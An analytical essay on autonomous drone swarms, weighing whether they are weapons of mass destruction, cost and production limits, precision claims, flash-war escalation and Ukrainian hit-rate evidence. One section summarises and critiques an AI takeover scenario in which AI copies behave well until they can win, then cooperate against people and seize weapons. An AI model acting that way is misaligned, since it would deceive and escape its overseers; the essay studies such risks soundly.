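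Whether a swarm qualifies as a weapon of mass destruction depends largely on which of the listed weapons it is compared with. Kallenborn's 1,000 drones would fall far short of an atomic bomb. A much larger swarm might be comparable to chemical weapons. By his figures, those killed about 90,000 people in all of the First World War, fewer than the 100,000 in Aguirre's estimate. But Kallenborn finds this comparison too loose to be useful, because assassins have used the toxin ricin to kill single people, and a handgun would also meet that standard.

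The definition also leaves open whether 10,000 drones are one weapon or 10,000. Drones that coordinate are easier to call one weapon, but Russell's argument would apply equally to drones that hunted separately. The definition does not mention how many people it takes to use a weapon, the factor that matters most to Russell and Aguirre. Aguirre's one-person test is therefore better read as a proposal for what the term should mean than as an application of existing law.

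Viveros Álvarez, a legal adviser at Mexico's Supreme Court, argues that a swarm counts as a weapon of mass destruction once it is large enough to do as much damage as the listed weapons. She draws on dissenting opinions by two judges of the International Court of Justice, one of whom wrote that nuclear weapons could "kill millions" with a single use. She acknowledges that no specific level of destruction marks the boundary. She also points out that the law of war already prohibits weapons that can't distinguish civilians from military targets. If Kallenborn is right about the software, such swarms may be unlawful even if they aren't classed as weapons of mass destruction.

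Calling swarms weapons of mass destruction would still have some legal effect. The Outer Space Treaty and the Seabed Treaty bar states from placing such weapons in space or on the ocean floor, and neither defines the term. Outside those two areas, Viveros Álvarez mainly hopes that the stigma would deter governments from using swarms and help bring about a new treaty.

Critics of the term "weapons of mass destruction" object that it already blurs the useful distinction between nuclear weapons and less deadly ones. They argue that before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it led people to fear the chemical and biological weapons that Iraq supposedly had as if they were nuclear. Applying the term to drones would add another weapon far less deadly than a nuclear bomb. Kallenborn replies that narrower terms have the same fault. "Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons", for instance, groups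 radiological devices, which pose little risk of immediate harm, with bombs that destroy cities. Such a list also provides no rule for deciding whether a new weapon belongs on it.

He also cites a 2012 *Washington Post* poll in which 17% of Americans favoured military involvement in Syria, but 63% said they would support it if the Syrian government used chemical weapons on its people. Because the question was about chemical weapons, he concludes that the term "weapons of mass destruction" was not what misled the public. The poll is weak evidence for that, since it didn't test whether using the term would have raised support further. His point about new weapons is stronger, because a list of weapon types can't show whether drones deserve the same treatment.

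Governments can restrict a weapon without calling it a weapon of mass destruction, as they did with landmines. Kallenborn notes that the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty but did join the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. He sees this as a reason to classify drone swarms as weapons of mass destruction. But the three powers may have given up chemical and biological weapons because they had little military use for them, whereas all three are developing drone swarms.

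## The view that autonomy changes the scale of damage little, or reduces it

Sceptics accept that software can replace the pilot of a small drone, but doubt this greatly raises the number of people an attacker can kill. Some think the need for factories, along with defences and costs, would keep the death toll far below that of a global catastrophe. Others argue that autonomous weapons would miss less often and kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, because they would have better sensors and feel no fear or anger.

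There is little disagreement that large weapons are an expensive way to kill many people, even when they are autonomous. Russell told Breaking Defense in 2019 that, with a new M1A2 tank costing around $9 million, there are "far cheaper ways to flatten a city". Fighter jets and cruise missiles also stay expensive when software controls them. The dispute about cheap mass killing is therefore almost entirely about small drones.

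### The cost of a million deaths

Maas and colleagues judge that swarms of autonomous weapons are unlikely to cause a global catastrophe in the near future, whether states or terrorists use them. They compare the prices of nuclear weapons with Aguirre's estimate that killing 100,000 people with a swarm would cost $40 million. An American B61 bomb costs an estimated $4.9 million, and a B-52H bomber that carries 20 of them costs another $42 million. A Minuteman III missile with three warheads costs $48.5 million, and estimates for a North Korean warhead range from $18 million to $53 million. Maas and colleagues conclude that swarms look less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction, "although not dramatically so".

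The cost difference depends on who is buying. If one B61 killed 100,000 people, the bomb alone would cost $49 per death, compared with Aguirre's figure of $400 for drones. At the North Korean prices, a bomb that killed as many people would cost between $180 and $530 per death, about the same as drones. The American prices also exclude the original research programme, which the United States paid for long ago but a new nuclear state would have to fund. An established nuclear power would therefore save no money by using swarms for mass killing, but a state without nuclear weapons might. Maas and colleagues similarly concede that swarms could compete with other weapons of mass destruction because they are easier to obtain, since they may depend less on materials that governments control closely.

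Maas and colleagues also cite a 1969 United Nations study, which put the cost of causing one civilian casualty per square kilometre at $2,000 with conventional weapons, $800 with nuclear, $600 with chemical and $1 with biological ones. They consider these figures outdated. But if the figures were even roughly right, Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons that same year shows that a low price isn't enough to make a state adopt a weapon.

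A high price would not necessarily stop a large state. At Aguirre's rate, a million deaths would cost $400 million. If drones cost $1,000 each and only one in twenty succeeded, the total would be $40 billion, less than the largest military powers spend in a year. Cost is a serious obstacle for small groups and poor states, but the other obstacles matter more for a major power.

### Production, delivery and political will

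A million deaths would take two million drones if half of them succeeded and each killed one person, or twenty million if one in twenty did. Maas and colleagues doubt that anyone could obtain so many soon. They cite a 2019 forecast by Janes, a defence information company, that the world would buy more than 80,000 surveillance drones and 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. The civilian market was much larger, with about five million consumer drones sold in 2020 and a forecast of 9.6 million for 2030. An attack on the scale of a global catastrophe could therefore become possible if all the commercial factories switched to making weapons. Insect-sized drones might be easier to make in huge numbers, but Maas and colleagues doubt that these could be used for much more than reconnaissance.

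The military forecast no longer looks accurate. In *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, an article for the US Army War College, Davis (2025) writes that Ukraine alone can afford to make four million drones a year. That figure covers all kinds of drones, most of which are not autonomous weapons, but it weakens any argument that relies on the military market being small.

Maas and colleagues say little about delivery, beyond noting that their cost and production figures exclude it. Delivery may be the harder problem. An attacker would have to move millions of drones within reach of their victims, in several parts of the world, before governments reacted. A terrorist group would also struggle to prepare such an attack unnoticed.

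Political will is the remaining obstacle. A nuclear-armed state that wanted to destroy a city could already do so, and Maas and colleagues expect that militaries might see swarms as an addition to their nuclear deterrents rather than a replacement. They also note that governments and activists have slowed or limited other new weapons, including blinding lasers and radiological weapons, often with more success than people first expected.

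But governments may want huge swarms for other reasons. Maas and colleagues grant that a state might greatly increase production if it expected to fight another major power and believed swarms would give it an advantage. In 2020 the US Navy discussed tactics for countering "super swarms" of up to a million drones. A government could build such a fleet to fight another military and later turn it on civilians, so its current lack of interest in mass killing is only limited reassurance.

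They consider two further objections to their conclusion. Mass production could make drones much cheaper, and each drone could carry a weapon that kills dozens or thousands of people, so fewer drones would be needed. They answer that the supply of those weapons would then limit the attack. In that case, most of the added damage would come from the weapon, and autonomy would only provide the means of delivering it.

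Maas and colleagues are less confident about governments that use autonomous weapons for mass repression or genocide at home. Such a government might face no air defences, would have its victims within reach and could continue for years, so several of the obstacles would disappear. However, their definition of a global catastrophe excludes a genocide inside one country, even if it kills more than a million people.

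Alexey Turchin, who studies global catastrophic risks, is somewhat more worried. According to Maas and colleagues, he and David Denkenberger argued that a large enough swarm could cause a global catastrophe, and that command errors in an automated army could do similar damage, but they thought widespread instability more likely. Elsewhere Turchin gives four conditions under which swarms could become a catastrophic risk:

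- More advanced technologies, such as artificial general intelligence, arrive late.
- Drones become extremely cheap to make.
- Defences against drones lag behind.
- Militaries accept swarms as a strategic weapon of attack.

Turchin presumably included the condition about advanced AI because he expects such AI to make drone swarms obsolete or bring larger dangers of its own. All four conditions have to hold together. If they were independent and each had a 50% chance, the probability of that would be about 6%. They probably aren't independent, because a military that wanted swarms would also pay to make them cheaper. Even if all four held, Turchin thinks swarms would be unlikely to threaten humanity's survival, though they could contribute to the collapse of civilisation in a world war.

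Turchin suggests that the price of a drone would have to fall below $1. That seems too strict if the threshold is a million deaths, because a rich state could afford enough drones for that at Aguirre's price of $100 each. It makes more sense for an attack on hundreds of millions of people. At the lower threshold, defences and military policy matter more than a further fall in price.

Physical weapons also run out of fuel and ammunition. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) contrast them with software agents, which can copy themselves. They compare a single rogue machine to an industrial accident, because a drone or robot that escaped human control would still need supplies and maintenance. The comparison fits less well for thousands of drones with the same fault, but fuel and ammunition would still limit the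 harm they could do.

### Scharre's dispute with the makers of *Slaughterbots*

Paul Scharre, who helped to write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, made some of these objections in December 2017, a month after the release of *Slaughterbots*. In the article, which his research institute excerpted as CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), he wrote that the film worked well as propaganda but failed as an argument for a ban. He accepted that the technology existed but disputed four assumptions about how people would use it, calling them anything from questionable to "completely fanciful". Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes all four. Russell, Aguirre, Tegmark and Conn published a reply to Scharre in January 2018.

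Scharre doubted that governments would mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction. *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* quotes a reply that cited the Switchblade, a small American drone with a wingspan of 0.6 metres, designed for use against people and already in mass production. The example shows that an army will buy small drones that kill people, but not that it would buy them to massacre a city, or that such drones can work without operators. Early versions of the larger Switchblade 600 needed operators.

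The film also assumes that nobody can defend against the drones. Scharre replied that every military technology has a countermeasure, that the US government was already working on several ways to stop small drones, and that "something as simple as chicken wire" could defeat the ones in the film. Russell and his co-authors doubted that defences would be ready in time. Scharre is surely right that defences are possible, but wire that could protect a window would do little for a crowd in a street. It is harder to know whether a country could protect enough places at once, and in 2017 neither side had evidence from a large attack.

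Scharre also rejected the assumption that governments can't keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists, and he doubted that terrorists could launch large, coordinated attacks. Russell's argument about scale partly answers the point about coordination, but it doesn't explain how the terrorists would obtain the drones, or move and prepare them unnoticed.

He also wrote that the technology behind crude autonomous weapons was "already too ubiquitous to stop". This is consistent with his confidence that governments can guard military-grade weapons if small attacks with improvised drones are hard to prevent but very large ones require an arms industry. Scharre concluded that a ban would not keep the technology from terrorists. Supporters of a ban could agree and still argue that a treaty should stop arms makers from mass-producing the weapons, because attacks on the scale shown in the film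 would be impossible without mass production.

His objections are therefore strongest against the film's plot, in which unknown attackers soon get hold of a military's drones. They are less relevant to the case of a government that builds the drones for its own use, which Aguirre came to consider far more dangerous.

### The contest between hiding and finding

Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) argue in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* that better sensors and missiles have made air warfare so deadly since the 1960s that both aircraft and air defences have to avoid detection while they search for each other. Israel, for instance, lost fifty aircraft in the first three days of the 1973 war with its Arab neighbours. Drones must also avoid detection, and an air force that sends them out without the skills and equipment to avoid enemy fire will lose them.

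Calcara and colleagues reject three popular claims about drones: that they favour the attacker, that they let weak forces match strong ones, and that they make close combat unnecessary. They tested them against the wars in Libya (2019–2020), Syria (2011–2021) and Nagorno-Karabakh (2020), where the forces differed in skill and defences. They argue that the results depended on trained people, air defences and electronic warfare, which interferes with an enemy's radar and radio signals. Drones also needed expensive support from other forces. An outside power could therefore restore the balance in a war with many drones by giving its ally better defences and skilled personnel.

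In the four-factor estimate, the share of weapons that survive therefore depends on the opponent and changes as both sides learn. Autonomy could help an attacker who lacks trained operators, and software that recognises vehicles makes them easier to find. The defender would respond by hiding the vehicles better, and could use similar software to spot incoming drones. If Calcara and colleagues are right, a jump in the hit rate early in a war would overstate the software's long-run effect.

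The study covers only large drones, which weigh more than 600 kilograms and fly at medium altitude for many hours. They are too expensive for an air force to lose many. An attacker with very cheap drones has less need to hide them, because it can accept heavy losses and send more. The study is therefore better evidence for scepticism about armed aircraft than against Russell's argument, which depends on huge numbers of small drones.

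The war in Ukraine has since tested the argument on a larger scale, and Calcara, Gilli and colleagues saw early support for it there. *Air Defense and the Limits of Drone Technology* (2022), their shorter version from July of that year, again stressed that drones were vulnerable to air defences and worked best with highly trained people. The Australian Army Research Centre takes a middle position, arguing that the war disproved both the belief that drones would be decisive through superior technology and the belief that defences would quickly neutralise them. Bateman and Feldstein (2026), in a discussion for the Carnegie Endowment, go further and describe drones as "reshuffling the balance of military power". These claims are mainly about who wins battles, and drones could change that a great deal without much increasing the number of deaths.

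### Whether better aim saves lives

Other sceptics think autonomy could reduce the damage. IEEE Spectrum's *Do We Want Robot Warriors to Decide Who Lives or Dies?* describes them as people who see autonomous weapons as a new class of precision-guided munitions that will lower casualties. Arkin is the best known. According to Dubber and Lazar, the design he proposed in 2009 was intended to make such weapons more reliable ethical agents than human soldiers.

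Autonomy could plausibly reduce damage. A frightened soldier may shoot at a figure in a doorway before he can see who it is, and a soldier who has just lost a friend may want revenge. A machine feels neither fear nor anger. It could also hold its fire until its sensors gave a clearer picture, even at the risk of being destroyed, because losing a machine is more acceptable than losing a soldier.

The benefit of better aim is easier to calculate. Suppose an army wants to hit ten targets. If 20% of the weapons that get past the defences hit, the army needs 50 such weapons, and 40 miss. If 80% hit, it needs 12 or 13, and two or three miss. With a hit rate of *p*, the number of misses for each hit is (1 − *p*)/*p*, which falls from 4 to 0.25 in this example. If most civilian deaths come from misses, a sixteenfold fall in misses would save many lives. An air force that can reliably hit one factory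 also has less reason to burn the district around it.

But the calculation assumes that the army has chosen the right targets. Suppose that one target in ten is a mistake, such as a family's car that someone took for a military vehicle. The army will then hit one wrong target for every nine correct ones, whether its hit rate is 20% or 80%. More generally, if a share *w* of the chosen targets is wrong, the army will hit *w*/(1 − *w*) wrong targets for each correct one at any hit rate. If the army fires as many weapons as before, better aim makes the errors deadlier, because the army will hit four in five of the wrongly chosen targets instead of one in five.

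Arkin's case therefore depends on whether software would choose targets better than soldiers do, as well as aim better. Scientific American's *Don't Let Robots Pull the Trigger* argues that it wouldn't choose better, because AI can't deduce people's intentions or recognise the small differences in behaviour that separate a civilian from a combatant. Image recognition has improved since the article was published, though this helps more with spotting vehicles than with judging people. A fair test would compare how often software and soldiers choose the wrong target under the same conditions, including the confusion and fear that Arkin's argument is about.

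The benefit of patience also depends on commanders letting a machine wait and look again. But according to Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind*, a frequent reason for wanting autonomous weapons is that fighting now moves too fast for people to decide. A commander who wants speed may set the software to fire on less evidence than a careful soldier would demand.

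The precision argument also applies only to armies that try to obey the law of war. Even if it is correct about those armies, it does not address Russell and Aguirre's fear of deliberate massacre.

Even a law-abiding army may strike more often once strikes become cheap. Davis explains the growth in drone use through Jevons's paradox, the nineteenth-century finding that more efficient engines increased the demand for coal. As sensors and computers became cheaper, armies bought many more precision weapons and found new uses for them. By Davis's estimate, one Javelin anti-tank missile costs as much as 130 small piloted drones. Dubber and Lazar describe a similar worry, raised in reports by the Red Cross, the United Nations and Human Rights Watch, that governments may use force more readily when it puts fewer of their own soldiers at risk.

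In the example above, the army would have to hit sixteen times as many targets before the number of misses returned to its old level. But if its error rate in choosing targets stayed the same, striking three times as many targets would mean hitting three times as many wrong ones.

Davis's figures show that armies are making and using many more drones, but not that more civilians die as a result. Some of the new strikes replace artillery fire, which also kills bystanders. Civilian deaths could fall even as precise strikes multiply if each drone replaces several shells that would have landed among houses, but they would probably rise if armies add drones while firing the same number of shells.

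## The view that the danger lies in who or what commands the weapons

A third group of writers worries more about who or what commands the weapons than about how many people each one kills. The largest military powers already own enough bombs and missiles to kill millions of people. On this view, they are held back partly by the need for many people to take part in a large attack. AI could put the weapons under the control of a few people or of an AI system that disobeys its owners. Automated forces could also start a war that nobody ordered.

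These writers think AI mainly affects the chance of an attack. To use invented numbers, if the chance of a war that kills ten million people rose from 0.1% to 0.2% a year, the expected toll would grow by 10,000 deaths a year, even if no weapon became more accurate. Nobody can measure such a probability well, which is one reason the evidence for this view consists mostly of arguments and analogies.

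### A drone army that needs few people

In January 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the dangers of AI. In it he imagines a swarm of millions or billions of armed drones, each steered by "powerful AI" and coordinated across the world by a stronger system. The swarm might defeat any other military, and it could suppress dissent at home by following every citizen. He defines powerful AI as software that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, and runs as millions of copies. He thinks it could be only a year or two away, but it could also take considerably longer.

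Amodei's main fear is that too few people would have their "fingers on the button". Autocrats today depend on soldiers and police to carry out their orders, and there are limits to how cruel most of those people are willing to be. One person with a drone army would not need their cooperation.

Paul Scharre, the defence analyst who criticised *Slaughterbots*, accepts part of this argument. In an interview with the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, he said that dictatorships have fallen because troops refused to fire on protesters. With enough autonomous weapons, he suggested, some of the communist governments that fell in Eastern Europe in 1989 might have survived. He also said that one commander can't direct 10,000 soldiers personally, so armies divide them into battalions, companies and platoons, each with its own leader who could refuse an order. A swarm could coordinate itself without those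 leaders.

The number of people needed to carry out an order matters even if most of them are obedient. Suppose an order to fire on a crowd needs ten unit commanders, and each has a one-in-ten chance of refusing. If they decide independently and a single refusal would stop the attack, it has about a 35% chance of going ahead. With one operator who is just as likely to refuse, the chance is 90%. Real commanders don't decide independently, since one refusal encourages others. Rulers also pick the units they trust most, and might need only a few of the ten.

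Soldiers are more likely to refuse to attack a crowd that includes their own families and neighbours. Refusal has protected foreigners much less. The crews who burned Tokyo in 1945, for example, carried out their orders. Removing soldiers from the decision would therefore make more difference to repression and coups than to attacks on other countries.

A coup normally requires its leaders to win over officers and troops, or at least to keep them in barracks. Amodei worries that AI could remove this requirement in democracies too. US laws, for example, restrict the use of the army against the country's population, but he thinks a government might get around such safeguards if its weapons needed very few operators. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest danger, followed by democracies with advanced AI, then other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and then AI companies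 themselves.

Scharre thinks the coup argument is right about the direction of the effect but has doubts about its size. He told 80,000 Hours that anyone who expects one person or a small group to seize a country this way should explain the specific steps. He thinks such a takeover would probably require armed forces much more automated than today's. He also questions a common belief in Washington that China will automate faster because its leaders distrust their own people. The Chinese officers he has talked to want to adopt AI but are sceptical of it and want people to supervise it.

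The main practical objection is that armed forces are divided and their drones need constant maintenance. The US Army and Air Force use similar drones from the same manufacturer, but the Army automates more of their operation. A plotter who controlled one fleet would still have to deal with the others. The people who build, transport and repair drones could also refuse to work. But mechanics might learn what the drones were for only after an attack, whereas a soldier facing a crowd knows before he fires. Their refusal could make it hard for a new ruler to keep power for years, but it might come too late to prevent the coup.

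Amodei's possible answer to these limits is his assumption that powerful AI would also speed up research and manufacturing. The largest version of his swarm depends heavily on that assumption, because at the four million drones a year that Davis gives for Ukraine, a billion drones would take 250 years to build. A few hundred thousand drones would be enough to frighten a city's population, and a large state could build those without help from AI. His argument is therefore much stronger for domestic repression than for world conquest, which needs both a huge increase in production and a large lead in AI.

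Amodei also considers whether other countries could stop such an army. He is not confident that nuclear deterrence would hold against powerful AI, and he thinks other countries' drones would be a match only if the AI behind them was comparable. The country with the best AI could use it to develop even better AI, so its lead might grow. A balance of power between countries would also not protect people from their own governments, which could use drones against citizens who had no such AI to defend them. This last point needs the fewest assumptions, because it holds even if several countries keep pace with one another.

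According to The Decoder, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, have accused Anthropic of exaggerating the risks of AI to influence regulation. LeCun says the rules it wants would mainly hurt competitors that release their models openly. Amodei rejects the accusation. A commercial motive would be a reason to want evidence for his argument about soldiers, though it would not make the argument wrong. His essay does not estimate what a drone army would cost or how many people it would still need. He writes that he does not mean to suggest the risks are certain, or even likely.

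### An AI system in command

Anyone who replaced disloyal soldiers with software would have to trust the software. If that software disobeyed, few armed people would be left to stop it. Other writers think this could happen without a coup, because governments and companies will give AI systems control of more and more machines for ordinary reasons.

Holden Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, which is what he means by defeat. He leaves aside why they would want to. He thinks they could succeed even if each one were no more capable than a skilled person working from a computer, because there could be so many of them.

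His estimate of their number depends on the fact that developing an AI system takes far more computing power than running it. Once training is over, its owner can use the same computers to run copies:

*copies that can run for a year = computing power used in training ÷ computing power one copy needs for a year*

Using figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky estimates that there would be several hundred million copies of the first human-level AI system, assuming it arrives around 2036. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and do research on how to run more copies on each one.

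Comparing the number of copies of a program to the size of an army, however, exaggerates the copies' immediate strength. A few hundred million copies could fly every military drone in the world, but only if someone had connected the drones to them. More copies would not add any missiles until they also controlled factories. The argument therefore depends heavily on what people let the copies control.

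Karnofsky expects people to let AI systems control a lot. In his main scenario, the systems spread through the economy because they are profitable, and they may come to operate robots, military drones and aircraft. They behave well for most of that time and wait to attack until they can win together. He thinks that even if they had no weapons at first, they could recruit human helpers, buy property and build up their own military equipment.

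One objection is that rival countries could use their own AI systems to defend themselves. Karnofsky answers in Cold Takes that this would not help if the systems on all sides cooperated against people. That is a strong assumption, because systems built by competing companies and trained by opposing armies to fight each other would all have to join the same side and keep the plan secret. Karnofsky assumes from the start that they would cooperate and doesn't explain why.

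Amodei takes a middle position on whether AI systems would turn on people. He rejects the claim that training will inevitably make them seek power, which he thinks rests on a vague argument with many hidden assumptions. But he expects some systems to behave in strange and harmful ways that their makers did not foresee. He thinks that if millions of copies of a powerful system tried to take over the world, they would have a fairly good chance of succeeding.

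Turchin and Denkenberger warn about command errors in an automated army, which could happen with a much less capable AI. The system would only have to act on a mistaken order or a faulty judgement while it controlled a large force. It could do this without planning a takeover, outwitting anyone or having any goals. A system needs less capability to do great harm when a government gives it control of more weapons.

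An AI system capable of defeating every army might have easier ways to do it. Karnofsky includes biological weapons and attacks on computer systems among its options. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that autonomous weapons concern him, but that biological weapons and the combination of AI with cyberattacks frighten him more. He also thinks someone who controlled the flow of information in a society would not need tanks to control its politics. If he is right, keeping AI out of weapons would block only one of several routes to a takeover.

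Armed drones could still matter, because a hostile system would have to stop people from switching off its computers. In Karnofsky's account, drones could defend the territory where the computers stand. A pathogen could not, although the threat of releasing one might make a government hesitate to attack. Karnofsky calls this part of his account necessarily speculative. Scharre complains more generally that writers on very advanced AI often reach a point where "magic happens" and they stop asking how anyone would build or move the robots.

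### Flash war

In Scharre's own scenario, the flash war, two countries' automated forces react to each other, and fighting starts or spreads before people can stop it. No plotter or disobedient machine is involved. He bases the idea on financial markets. In the Flash Crash of 2010, trading programs reacting to one another set off a sudden collapse in share prices, according to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania. Regulators then introduced circuit breakers, which suspend trading in a share when its price moves too fast. Scharre pointed out in Foreign Policy (2018) that battlefields have nothing similar.

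The analogy holds only if rivals automate their forces to keep up with each other and those forces meet in situations that nobody has tested. The forces must then respond by escalating their attacks too fast for people to intervene, with nobody able to stop both sides.

Militaries face real but uneven pressure to automate. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors used machines that made worse decisions, but faster. Warships' air defences can already fire by themselves, though Scharre says forces have rarely used those automatic modes in conflict. He thinks whole battles could take 30 or 40 years to become too fast for people to manage, largely because armies are slow to adopt new ways of fighting. He admits that AI has repeatedly advanced faster than he expected, so his timetable may be too long.

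Opposing systems would almost certainly not have been tested against each other before they met in combat. An army can rehearse against its own guess at the enemy's software, but the enemy will keep the real program secret and may change it the day before a battle. Traders had a similar problem in 2010, although they operated in the same market every day.

It is less clear whether the systems would then escalate. Programmers could instruct them to hold back when in doubt. But Scharre is concerned that leaders in a crisis often give ambiguous orders, such as permitting force in self-defence while also saying not to start a war. An officer can usually work out what that means in the circumstances, but Scharre is cautious about expecting the same of software. Researchers have begun to test this in simulations.

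The analogy is weakest on speed. Trading programs act within milliseconds, while Scharre estimates that missiles might take 20 minutes to arrive, more than a million times as long. An exchange of missiles could last several hours, and even a very fast ground invasion would take days. People would have time to intervene in the later stages, if they knew what was happening and could still communicate. But attacks on computer networks can unfold in seconds or minutes, and Scharre expects people to hand over control to machines much sooner there.

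A more serious difference between markets and war is that an exchange can halt trading for everyone at once, but no authority can halt two armies. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law nevertheless sees circuit breakers as a promising model for military AI. An army could design its weapons to stop and wait for orders after an unexpected exchange of fire. In a crisis that neither side wants to turn into a war, the pause would do little harm and might give leaders time to talk. But during a war, a side that paused alone could lose ships or aircraft while it waited, so its commanders would be tempted to switch the circuit breaker off.

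States also have strong reasons to keep the ability to stop their own weapons, since few leaders would want software to start a war they hadn't chosen. This objection has some historical support. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that there are no real examples of accidental wars, although leaders have often miscalculated. He doubts that a collision between American and Chinese drones would lead to a full-scale war unless one side was looking for an excuse.

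But a stop control can't undo what has already happened. If an automated system sank a ship, the other country might not know whether anyone had ordered the attack, and its leaders might feel that they had to retaliate. Scharre recalls "Remember the Maine!", the American slogan after the loss of a warship in 1898. Machines would fire the first shots, but people would decide to continue, and they could use every weapon they had. This slower kind of escalation is more plausible than a war fought entirely by machines, and it doesn't require weapons that react in milliseconds.

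AI might also make deliberate wars more likely. Governments can count an opponent's tanks and aircraft, but they can't easily tell whose swarm software is better, so both sides may expect to win. Scharre thinks people tend to overestimate what AI can do, which would make such mistakes more common. But better surveillance makes it harder to prepare a surprise attack. American intelligence saw Russia preparing for its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and AI could help more countries detect such preparations. Scharre doesn't claim to know which effect would be larger.

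### Where the three views disagree

People who see autonomous drones as weapons of mass destruction, sceptics, and people who worry about command give different answers to six questions, or attach different importance to them:

- How much does autonomy raise hit rates in a real war? Aguirre's estimate of the cost of mass killing needs half of the drones to succeed. A ruler who wanted to frighten his own citizens could manage with far fewer hits.
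- Does software choose better targets than people do, and do armies strike more often when it finds targets faster? Arkin's hope that machines will save civilians depends on both answers.
- Can defences stop large numbers of cheap drones, and can factories make enough of them? Sceptics rely on these obstacles, which matter less for repression at home.
- Could a small group or an AI system gain control of many weapons? Scharre's flash war doesn't require it, whereas a coup or an AI takeover by force would be impossible without it.
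- How often do AI systems make serious mistakes or escalate a fight? Russell's attacker could accept a drone that failed half the time, but a single failure during a crisis could start a war.
- Would limits on autonomy reduce the damage? A ban on mass-producing small anti-personnel drones would address Russell's main fear. A rule that a person must approve each attack would make a flash war less likely, but it would do little against a ruler who ignored it.

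## How much autonomy has raised hit rates in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine offers the most combat evidence on how much autonomy raises hit rates, because both armies use millions of small drones. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, by Kateryna Bondar (CSIS, March 2025), puts the success rate of drone strikes at about 10–20% without autonomous navigation and 70–80% with it. If those rates are right, Aguirre's assumption that half of an attacker's drones succeed looks low, at least where a person has already found the targets. But the figures come from interviews rather than a trial, and other evidence suggests a smaller gain for competent pilots.

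### What Bondar's interviewees reported

The most common attack drone in Ukraine is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small quadcopter whose pilot wears goggles that show the view from its camera. Most are one-way attack drones, which the pilot normally steers until impact. With the software that Bondar studied, the pilot flies the drone to the area, finds a target and confirms it. The software then flies the last 100 to 1,000 metres, according to Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones*. This is called terminal guidance. Bondar concluded that full autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield.

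The final approach is hard to fly by hand. The radio signal can lag by two or three seconds, long enough for a moving vehicle to change position. Hills and buildings block the signal as the drone descends, and jammers can cut it off. Software on the drone can fly the approach without the signal.

Bondar interviewed dozens of Ukrainian military officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. She reports that several, from different military organisations and companies, agreed on the success rates. Their agreement is some evidence for those rates, but the manufacturers had software to sell, and people in the same small industry may have been repeating the same estimate.

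Bondar's summary, that strikes became "three to four times more likely to succeed", fits only the top of her 10–20% range for the original success rate. Going from 20% to 70–80% is a 3.5- to 4-fold increase, but going from 10% is a seven- to eightfold increase. The starting rate also depends on the pilot. Front-line operators told Bondar that missions with cheap FPV drones usually succeed 10–15% of the time, while highly skilled pilots reach 30–50%. For those pilots, a 75% success rate would be only 1.5 to 2.5 times higher.

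CSIS also reports that crews with the software often needed one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. If each drone has the same independent chance *p* of hitting, a crew needs 1/*p* drones on average for one hit. That is about eight drones at 12% and 1.3 at 75%, so the drone counts are consistent with the hit rates. But they may not be separate evidence, since an interviewee could have worked out one from the other.

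### The gain from a hundred drones

If 100 drones arrive near their targets, a 15% hit rate produces 15 hits and a 75% hit rate produces 75, five times as many. This assumes that the number of weapons launched, the share that survive defences and the damage per hit stay the same.

Accuracy is hard to separate from survival in Bondar's figures. She lists jamming among the reasons for the low success rate, so she probably counts drones lost to jamming as failures. If so, the 15 and 75 hits are per 100 drones launched, and multiplying them by a survival rate would count the same losses twice.

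Autonomy may reduce the damage done by each hit. Bondar writes that precision was "not very high" and that operators expected a strike within a reasonable radius. The drone would probably hit the tank or trench, but might only disable a tank that a skilled pilot would have destroyed. If the average hit did a third less damage, a fivefold gain in hit rate would increase total damage by a factor of only about 3.3.

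Soldiers can learn to use the software in 30 minutes to a day. The basic Ukrainian course for drone pilots takes about five weeks, according to *I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025). An army with more drones than trained pilots could therefore launch more drones by using the software.

In 2024 the software had almost no effect on the war overall. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones that year, out of nearly two million. If those 10,000 hit 75% of the time and the rest 15%, the average hit rate was 15.3%. Bondar told Breaking Defense that the true number of AI-guided drones might be much higher, and estimated that the military wanted at least half of its 2025 purchases to have the software. If half had it, the same hit rates would triple the average to 45%.

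If this plan made half the drones three or four times as likely to hit, the whole fleet would score 2 to 2.5 times as many hits. Breaking Defense's estimate of "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power" is too high, because it would also require five or six times as many drones.

### One team's record

Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, served for six months in 2024 and 2025 with a Ukrainian team that flew ordinary radio-controlled FPV drones. By his count, 43% of the team's sorties hit the intended target and exploded. The rate drops to 20–30% if it includes missions the team had to refuse because of weather, technical faults or interference. The reported success rate for the same team can therefore vary by up to about a factor of two, depending on whether refused missions are counted.

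Enemy jamming brought down the drone in 31% of the sorties. Signals from other drones caused at least another 3% to fail, and unannounced Ukrainian jamming caused about 3% more. If software had saved all those drones and each had hit its target, the team's success rate would have risen to about 80%. That is close to Bondar's upper figure but less than double what the team achieved without the software. The real gain would have been smaller, because terminal guidance helps only after the pilot has found the target, and jamming can bring a drone down before then.

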